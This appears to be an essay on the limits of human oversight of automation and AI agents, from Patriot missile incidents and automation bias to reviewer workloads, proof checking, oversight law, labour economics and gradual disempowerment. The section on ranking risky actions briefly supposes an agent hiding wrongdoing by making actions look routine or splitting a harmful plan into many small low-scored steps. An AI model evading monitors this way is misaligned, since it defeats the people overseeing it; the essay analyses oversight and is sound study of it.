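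In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, describes what happened after the Tornado's loss. Commanders put the launchers on standby so that people would get a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter. The added delay failed because one of the people in charge didn't know, or forgot, how it worked.

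The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted three aircrew killed in the two incidents. It also judged the Patriot a substantial success, since enemy missiles did no damage in the areas it defended. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and the Patriots shot down two, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 targets were friendly. When real threats are this rare, a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

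The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley doubts this is enough, because he thinks people are very poor at staying alert for long periods and then intervening well. He reports that a general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. After the second incident, the US Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took the batteries out of the war. This did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles at them, but in a heavier attack the same rule could have led to many more deaths than the two mistakes did.

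### Volume

Suppose a company's AI agents take 2,000 actions an hour, such as paying invoices and answering customers, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one. She can check 120 an hour, or 6 per cent. If she picks them at random and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them, she stops 4.8 per cent of all errors. The company would need 17 reviewers to check everything, and they would still miss a fifth of the errors.

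She might also struggle to pay attention. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the agents make two errors an hour, and she sees one about every eight hours. Reading invoices is more active than watching a dial, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit may not apply. But a reviewer who sees one mistake a day will probably start to expect none. If the agents become ten times as accurate, she will see one about every two weeks.

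If she instead spent three seconds on each action, she would see 60 per cent of them. She would then stop more errors than before as long as she caught more than 8 per cent of the errors in those actions. Skimming might work well for finding a payment with an extra zero, but it would be useless for finding a contract clause that is plausible and wrong.

Scientists already have more AI output than they can easily test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research but also spent a lot of time checking AI output. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to experiments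 and validation, and they also found a shift towards safer questions.

These are scientists' own estimates, from research led by Google, which sells AI. But an increase in untested ideas isn't an especially flattering result for Google, and it makes sense because AI can propose 100 new compounds in a few minutes, while a laboratory needs days or weeks to test each one. More careful reading wouldn't remove that delay. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

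Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers elsewhere, so this is only a rough measure of how often they question ChatGPT. The pattern suggests that they concentrate on the harder cases, which is sensible when nobody has time to check everything.

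### Understanding

Hiring more reviewers won't help if none of them can tell a good decision from a bad one. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person checking them has no clear basis for rejecting any. She called the checker's job "an impossible task". Wiener compared the problem to slavery in ancient Rome, where owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent master.

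Bainbridge's argument is weaker when results are easier to judge than decisions. An operator who couldn't have chosen the right valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing. But in medicine or economic policy, a bad result may appear years later or have several possible causes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested it in a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. One group saw correct advice from a chatbot on six written cases, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. This gap overstates how much the errors hurt, because part of it exists only because the first group had correct advice to copy. Still, the training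 didn't fully protect the doctors from automation bias.

Experience seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but only partly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was right and about 45 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

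The best-known field evidence on loss of skill comes from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. These were experienced doctors, so a decline of about a fifth within months is worrying. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and differences in the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

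Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of supervisors, who, unlike the first, would not have learned to run an automated plant by hand. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested something similar at Anthropic by asking 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who wrote the code themselves. Engineers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who only had it write the code, so the way people use AI may matter a lot. The quiz followed a single short task, so it is weak evidence of what the engineers would know after a year.

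Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Some operators evidently wanted the practice, since managers at one plant she knew of had to be present at night to stop them from switching to manual. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely fail and their operators therefore get the least experience from ordinary work.

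### Reviewing the riskiest actions

The reviewer who can see only 6 per cent of the agents' actions can have software rank them all by risk and check those at the top. Suppose the top 6 per cent contain half of all the errors. If she still catches 80 per cent of the errors she sees, she stops 40 per cent of the total, compared with 4.8 per cent when the actions are chosen at random. No other remedy improves the same reviewer's results as much. The ranking can also take account of harm, by putting a $1 million payment ahead of a late reply to a customer.

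The result depends on how good the ranking is. In the routing experiments by Xu and colleagues, an AI's confidence was often a poor guide to whether it was right. An agent trying to hide something would make its actions look routine. A harmful plan might also consist of 500 small steps, such as $100 payments, that all rank low when the software scores them one at a time.

The company can check the ranking by having her spend some of her time reviewing randomly chosen actions. At 20 an hour, she would review 800 in a 40-hour week. If one action in 1,000 is an error, she would see fewer than one error a week on average, so it could take months to notice that the software was ranking a certain kind of error too low.

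### Delays and spending limits

A delay gives people time to notice a mistake before it takes effect. Banks can hold a large transfer for a few hours, and most customers will hardly mind. But a delay doesn't increase the number of actions a reviewer can check. If agents propose 2,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 120, the queue grows by 1,880 an hour however long each action is held. Delays therefore work best for a few important actions, and they don't work when the response must be immediate, as in missile defense.

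Automatic limits can work without anyone paying attention. If Knight had linked its account's $2 million limit to the trading system, the orders would have stopped almost at once. The SEC's rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a preset amount of capital. Knight's main risk monitor could only report trades after they had happened, and it was useful only if someone was watching it.

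A similar limit could cap how much an AI agent may spend, how many files it may delete or how many people it may email. People set the cap in advance, when they have time to think, and software enforces it at full speed. But small limits add up, so a thousand agents that may each spend $1,000 a day can lose $1 million a day. Some kinds of harm, such as revealing a patient's medical history, are also hard to cap with a number because a single action can be too many.

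Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but stopping also has to be safe, and she pointed out that an aircraft in flight can't just shut down. She thought people shouldn't build a process that can fail within seconds if nobody can build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also suggested making the computer decide at a pace and by methods that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. This would help the operator keep up with the computer's decisions and understand them, but a company that did it would give up much of the benefit of automation, and its competitors might not.

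### AI that helps the reviewer

Another approach is to have AI explain or criticise the work of other AI. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that it will be easier to point out a lie than to defend one. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers, and software checked whether their quotations were real. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent.

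Those gains are large, but the judges mainly lacked information, which a quotation can supply. A judge who lacks ability may be harder to help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges on a broader set of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate worked better than advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

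If reading a debate takes five minutes, a person can judge 12 an hour, or 0.6 per cent of the 2,000 actions. Debate therefore makes more sense for approving an agent's overall plan than for checking each step.

A company could instead have a second AI review every action without a human. If it caught 80 per cent of the errors, it would stop almost 17 times as many as the human reviewer who picks actions at random. But Shi and colleagues found that different models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the second AI may miss the errors that matter most. People would also have to set the reviewing AI's instructions and check a sample of its decisions, which is a much smaller and more realistic job than approving the agents' actions.

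### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and some areas of software, people can rely on a proof checker such as Lean, whose core is fairly small and well tested, instead of trusting either AI. The check works no matter who wrote the proof, how fast they wrote it, or whether anyone understands it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely by itself, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof came to 13 million lines, or about 14 a second. The original proof from 1995 was 129 pages and took months to verify.

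The same method can show that software has certain properties. Programmers usually look for bugs by running a program on many inputs, but they can't try them all. A proof can cover every input up to a given size. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases it first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

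The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take a person about 25 years to read at one line a second for eight hours each working day. Proof checking therefore completely overcomes the limits of speed and volume, at least for the question the proof answers.

That question can be quite narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 test programs, about two for each library, with inputs of less than 64 megabytes. Each program is guaranteed to finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks, assuming that the processor and operating system behave like their mathematical model. These guarantees are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a payroll program could have all these properties and still calculate salaries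 incorrectly.

To rule that out, someone would have to write down exactly what the right salary is, including overtime, sick leave and tax. The checker could then confirm that the program follows this *specification*, but not that the specification is what the company wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so mathematicians can easily see that Claude proved the right statement. A specification for a hospital's scheduling system might be hundreds of pages long, and an error in it would be as hard to find as an error in the software.

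Some goals may be impossible to specify this way. A company could prove that its agents never send more than $10,000 without a signature, but it would struggle to define a fair hiring decision precisely enough to prove anything about it. Wiener's bottle factory has the same problem, because a proof that its program maximises production would not keep the owner from going bankrupt.

### Human oversight in law

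Lawmakers have mostly responded to these difficulties by requiring human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Companies must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

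Article 14 improves on a bare signature requirement because it lists what the person must be able to do, but it can't make people good at doing it. A reviewer could understand automation bias well and still get only 30 seconds for each case. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the legal meaning of effective oversight is still unclear, and recommends asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect.

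Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, made the strongest criticism in a 2022 paper that Wilson and colleagues quote. He argued that rules requiring human oversight depend on an assumption the evidence doesn't support, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The rules can then "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Suppose a welfare agency's algorithm is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, too often to be allowed to decide alone, so the agency has a caseworker approve each decision. If she corrects a tenth of the mistakes and adds none, 18 per cent of the decisions will still be wrong, but the agency can say that a person made them.

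The human supervisor may also get the blame. After the F/A-18's loss, an army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

Adding a person to an automated decision can even weaken the legal protection of the people it affects. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might therefore avoid its obligations under these rights by having someone approve whatever the computer recommends. Regulators have tried to prevent this, and the British regulator insists that the human input be meaningful, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it is.

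Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that their oversight works. This seems right, and the models and experiments in earlier sections suggest what to measure. An agency could insert known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and record how many she catches. If she catches one in ten, the agency should treat the algorithm as if it were deciding alone and ask whether that would be acceptable.

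Governments have had the same argument about autonomous weapons, which they have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Many want a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further talks in New York, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments had not begun formal negotiations on one by the end of 2025.

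They would also have to agree on what human control means. Hawley writes that American air defence systems have had to be under "positive human control" for about 20 years, but that nobody has clearly defined the term. He says that in practice it can mean little more than having someone sitting at the controls. A treaty that only required a person to approve each attack would have allowed the attack on the Tornado, because the Patriot crew decided to fire. To prevent a repeat, the treaty would have to set the minimum time and information the person needs, and forbid attacks when either is lacking.

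## Economic incentives and how AI is used at work

Giving reviewers enough time and information to check AI's work costs money, so a company that does it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Economists disagree about whether competition will push businesses towards AI that works with people or AI that replaces them.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that building human-like AI lowers most people's *bargaining power*, their ability to insist on a share of a business's earnings because it needs them. If an accountant brings in $100,000 a year and nobody else can do her work, she can ask for most of that. Once software can do the same work for $30,000, her employer has no reason to pay her more than about $30,000.

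The trap in Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" is political: a fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but people who contributed nothing to production would have little power to stop the machines' owners from ending the arrangement. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers and the winners mostly didn't. He also points out that much useful knowledge used to exist only in people's heads, where no company could own it. A company can own and copy software, so moving knowledge into machines also concentrates decision-making power.

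Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, businesses and governments all favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Businesses find it easy to replace a worker with a machine and measure the saving. Governments tax labour more heavily than equipment. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated effective tax rates of more than 25 per cent on labour and about 5 per cent on equipment and software in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). If a job costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine before tax, taxes of 25 per cent on the worker and 5 per cent on the machine raise those costs to $125 and $115.50, so the company automates even though the machine uses more resources.

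He also argues that augmentation creates more value. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job of his time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but nothing like modern medicine. That is a good argument against only copying what people already do. But it assumes that the machines couldn't invent anything, which looks much weaker now that AI proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

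His historical evidence is also less clear than he suggests. He credits augmentation with most of the tenfold growth in wages since 1820, but factories automated weaving and much other work in the same period, and cheaper goods meant that wages bought more.

### Automating one person's task can help another

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, replied to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that the same program can automate one person's task and augment another's. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, a skill that navigation software automated. This hurt the taxi drivers but let many people who could already drive earn money as drivers. Conversely, a tool that augments highly educated workers can increase inequality. The three economists would therefore judge AI by its effects on workers,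 not by whether its developers set out to copy a human skill.

A recent case supports them. In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, writes that one company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. The same tool augments the executives and automates the analysts' work. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending those queries.

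The reply doesn't refute the argument about bargaining power. Automated navigation gave the new drivers work only because nobody had yet automated the driving. Anyone else with a licence and a phone could replace them, and now a robotaxi can too.

Augmentation can also reduce employment. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. If customers have the same number of problems as before, the company needs about 13 per cent fewer agents. Employment grows only if demand grows faster than productivity. The number of airline pilots grew this way after the invention of the jet engine, because people flew so much more.

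### Worker-supporting AI

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to steer AI towards uses that support workers. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they favour AI that creates new tasks for people or lets them do more expert work. For example, AI could help a nurse make some decisions that now require a doctor. They think companies will develop too little of this kind of AI on their own, partly because many managers see AI mainly as a way to cut labour costs.

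They propose equal taxes on hiring people and on buying equipment or software, public money for research on tools that complement workers, and limits on surveillance at work. They also want workers to have more say in how employers introduce AI. A government unit with its own AI experts would advise regulators and help public schools and health programmes decide which tools to buy.

Equal taxes look like the safest of these policies because nobody has to decide which tools are complements. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to specific mandates for the same reason. Public purchasing could have a large effect, since governments pay for so much education and health care. Research funding is riskier. For example, a tool that helps nurses also records how they correct it, and those records could be used to train a version that works without a nurse.

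All these policies assume that people still have something to contribute that machines can't supply more cheaply.

### Wages when machines can do all essential work

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) drops that assumption. Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing resources, or *compute*, and the supply of compute grows without limit.

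He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. *Supplementary* work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, can stay fixed without holding growth back. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, its amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

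In the simplest version, all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills. The model then needs four quantities:

- *Q* is the total amount of compute.
- *H* is the number of workers.
- *E* is the compute needed to replace one worker.
- *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute produces.

In the long run,

total output = *A* × (*Q* + *E* × *H*), and each worker's wage = *A* × *E*.

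A worker earns what it would cost to replace her with compute. The *labour share*, the part of total income that goes to workers, is *E* × *H* divided by (*Q* + *E* × *H*). Suppose there are 100 workers, each worth 10 units of compute, and a unit produces $5,000 a year:

| Compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 units | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 units | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
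| 99,000 units | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The economy grows fiftyfold and wages don't change. Supplementary work wouldn't help, because it pays less than the compute needed to automate it would cost. If it paid more, companies would automate it.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to, so in a competitive market they won't accept less than that in total. The proof requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

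The guarantee also covers only the total, so some workers could lose a lot. If compute is the limiting factor, companies automate each task gradually and workers have time to move. If compute is plentiful and AI suddenly learns the last task a profession had left, wages in that profession drop at once.

How soon this could happen depends on how much compute it takes to do a worker's job. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and one brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people and account for half of all income, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, which would take more than 16 years at one doubling a year. But AI doesn't need to simulate a brain to translate a contract, so the compute required may be far lower.

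The proof about wages assumes that people have the right to leave and produce for themselves, but Brynjolfsson's argument gives a reason to doubt that they could keep that right. Restrepo himself writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AI economy "we would not be missed", which implies that a general strike would no longer threaten anyone.

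His list of possible bottlenecks includes decision making and policing. In the model, a person's decision is worth only as much as the compute needed to reproduce it, and nobody cares whether a person made it. People who do care would have to protect human decision making by law, because the market wouldn't.

### Two companies and an approval step

Suppose two insurers, A and B, use AI to settle claims, and each has employees approve every payment. Each would make $100 million a year before the cost of approval, which takes $10 million in wages. Approval also makes customers wait, so if only one insurer drops it, that insurer takes $15 million of profit from the other. Without approval, an insurer makes extra mistakes that do $40 million of harm a year. The insurer bears $16 million of this through refunds and lost goodwill, and its customers bear the rest.

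| Yearly profit | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps approval | A: $90m, B: $90m | A: $75m, B: $99m |
| A drops approval | A: $99m, B: $75m | A: $84m, B: $84m |

Whatever B does, A makes $9 million more by dropping approval, and B is in the same position. So both drop it and make $84 million, although they would have made $90 million if both had kept it.

An insurer does better by dropping approval, whatever the other insurer does, if the extra mistakes cost it less than the cost of approval plus the profit at stake, which total $25 million in this example. If the mistakes also cost each insurer more than $10 million, as they do here, both end up worse off than if both had kept approval. If they cost each insurer less than $10 million, both insurers gain and only their customers lose.

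A court could change this by making each insurer pay more than $25 million of the $40 million in harm, because keeping approval would then be the insurer's best choice. A rule requiring all insurers to keep approval would also work if the expected penalty for breaking it were more than $9 million. A $30 million fine with a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough.

Liability gives companies no reason to keep approvers who catch too few mistakes to justify their cost, which is an advantage. If dropping approval did only $5 million of harm, insurers who had to pay for all of it would still rightly drop approval, because it costs them $10 million. A rule requiring approval would force them to keep paying for it.

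But even full liability can fail to keep approval in place when competition is strong. If the AI became so fast that $35 million of profit would move to an insurer that dropped approval, dropping it would gain each insurer $45 million and cost it $40 million. Both would drop approval again, and each would make only $60 million. Gwern's argument that tools become agents relies on this kind of competitive pressure. A rule requiring both insurers to keep approval would still work, and it would be worth having unless customers valued the shorter wait very highly.

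Liability also does little to prevent rare disasters. If dropping approval creates a 1 per cent chance each year of $5 billion of harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. A company with $200 million in assets can't lose more than $200 million, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, adds that liability law depends on linking an actor, an action and a harm. A court may be unable to do this when thousands of interactions between AI agents led to the damage.

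Waiting for people does delay AI agents in practice, though the numbers in the example are invented. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person.

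Some companies are already automating approval. Neely describes one that cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 per cent after it started using an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. The company still has rules, but people will read far fewer of the documents.

### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index contains some of the most detailed public data on how people divide work with an AI. Claude sorts a sample of anonymised conversations into five types. Anthropic counts two as automation, in which the user either hands over a task ("translate this document") or hands it over and then sends back comments ("make it more casual"). The other three count as augmentation, in which the user works on something with Claude, asks it to check their work, or asks it to explain something.

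| Conversations on Claude.ai | Augmentation | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

When Anthropic (2026) published the November figures in January, it thought the underlying trend was still towards automation. The augmentation share then rose slightly, to 53 per cent in February, according to PPC Land. These figures cover Anthropic's website for the general public. Automation is much more common when businesses connect Claude to their own software.

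The split measures how people talk to Claude, not whether they do better work with its help. A conversation in which a user asks for an explanation and misunderstands it still counts as augmentation. It also doesn't measure who has the final say, since someone who asks for a translation may check every line before using it.

The website's figures can also stay the same while work as a whole becomes more automated. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that programming was moving from conversations on the website to more automated tools. Suppose 53 of every 100 conversations are augmentation, and 20 with the same mix of uses move to a tool that does the work without further input. Augmentation still makes up 53 per cent of the conversations left on the website, but its share of all the work has fallen to about 42 per cent.

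In its June report, Anthropic (2026) measured delegation more directly by having Claude rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much it had decided by itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, than in Anthropic's chat and office products. Differences in tasks explain only about a third of the gap. For example, people who wrote a blog post in the chat or office products typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those who wrote one in Claude Code typically gave one instruction.

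A gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Sonnet-class models. This modestly supports Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, because it suggests that a product's design, which companies can choose, affects how much people delegate. But the gap may also exist because people who like to delegate choose Claude Code.

Anthropic has an interest in these results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company benefits from making its technology look revolutionary to customers and investors. It also benefits from reassuring the public that people remain involved. These interests conflict, so it's hard to say which conclusion any bias would favor. The method is public, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check how Claude classified them.

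### Employment and pay

According to Neely, two-thirds of the companies in Anthropic's interviews said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described eliminating someone's job. Most of the hiring reductions came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. These managers said directly that AI was the cause, which statistics can't show. But they are Anthropic's own customers, and a manager may credit AI for a hiring freeze rather than admit that sales are weak.

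Unemployment figures show little sign of an effect from AI so far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. This comparison could miss young people who never got a first job in those occupations.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and it remained after they allowed for changes that affected a whole company. This is better evidence that AI is a cause than any national total, but it isn't an experiment, and higher interest rates or earlier overhiring may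 have reduced employment more in the same occupations.

The labour share of US income is the measure closest to Restrepo's model, but it is the least useful for identifying a cause. It has fallen from a peak around 1970, decades before today's chatbots, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies as well as technology. The share can also fall while pay rises. If total income grows by 5 per cent and pay by 4 per cent, a labour share of 50 per cent drops to about 49.5 per cent.

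Stable employment data now may be a poor guide to what happens later. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the growth rate. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects worsen only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in history.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. They say economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to treat people well.

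The losses could reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money without employees could spend it lobbying for weaker labour laws, and a government that got most of its tax revenue from those companies would depend less on its voters. Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, because the owners would still be competing, like the two insurers.

One objection is that people would keep their votes and property even if nobody needed their work. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test, since their governments also get money without much help from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they predate the oil money, although Norway still needs its citizens as police officers and soldiers.

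Mowshowitz was more pessimistic on 4 December, claiming that the alternatives to handover are "severely unstable and would fall apart." In the terms of the insurer example, an arrangement is unstable if someone gains by leaving it and the others can't impose a large enough penalty. This is a serious problem for superintelligence, because a country or company that broke an agreement to keep people in charge might gain far more than $9 million and might soon be too powerful for anyone to punish.

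But he is judging the proposals he has seen, which doesn't prove that no arrangement could last. Whether one would last depends on how quickly others could detect a violation and how much the violator would gain before then. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop by themselves. So at least some developers might welcome a binding rule, just as the insurers would welcome one that bound them both.

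Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more hopeful view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

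McCrory's unemployment figures support their view of the pace so far. According to Fortune, he also says that there is no job on the US Labor Department's list for which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct AI systems and catch their errors. At Anthropic, agents work six hours for every hour an employee works, which shows that an organisation built around AI can change much faster. If such companies win customers from slower ones, as in the test Ball proposed, the average company's caution won't protect anyone for long.

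A slow pace is also consistent with the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Fortunato makes a similar point: each decision to delegate can be sensible even as people's formal authority drifts further from what they actually control. The slow pace that Kapoor and his co-authors describe would give governments time, but its value depends on whether they use it to write rules like the one that binds both insurers. Governments would first need to know who is actually deciding. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to report how much of their own development work they have automated.

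## What technology leaders say and what their companies do

Until governments pass binding rules, companies decide for themselves how much control over AI to leave with people. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that people must stay in control. This is a popular position and they lose nothing by saying so, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do when keeping people in control becomes expensive. Turning away a customer or stopping a training run is better evidence, because a company that didn't mean what it said would have little reason to do either.

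### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made one of the more detailed promises. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposed systems that are extremely capable in particular fields, such as medicine or energy, but have "real restrictions on autonomy". In Aguirre's terms, he would limit autonomy and generality while letting intelligence grow. He expects this approach to deliver "almost all the benefits of AI", which implies giving up some of them, and he wrote that Microsoft would not put building superintelligence above everything else. He also admitted that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. Microsoft would then be like an insurer that keeps its approval step after a rival has dropped its own, and Suleyman accepts that companies and governments will have to coordinate.

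Suleyman's main example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which solved 85 per cent of diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. He thinks doctors and patients would welcome the "extra support". But to improve on the system's accuracy, a doctor who was right 20 per cent of the time would have to be about 23 times as likely to overrule it when it was wrong as when it was right, assuming their errors were independent. The journal chooses very hard cases, so the gap is probably much smaller in an ordinary clinic. Still, an AI confined to one field can leave experts in that field with little to add.

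The limit on generality also looks loose. Suleyman wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and get things done, which is a very broad role. In his essay, he names no ability that Microsoft could build but has decided to leave out, so it is hard to say what would break the promise.

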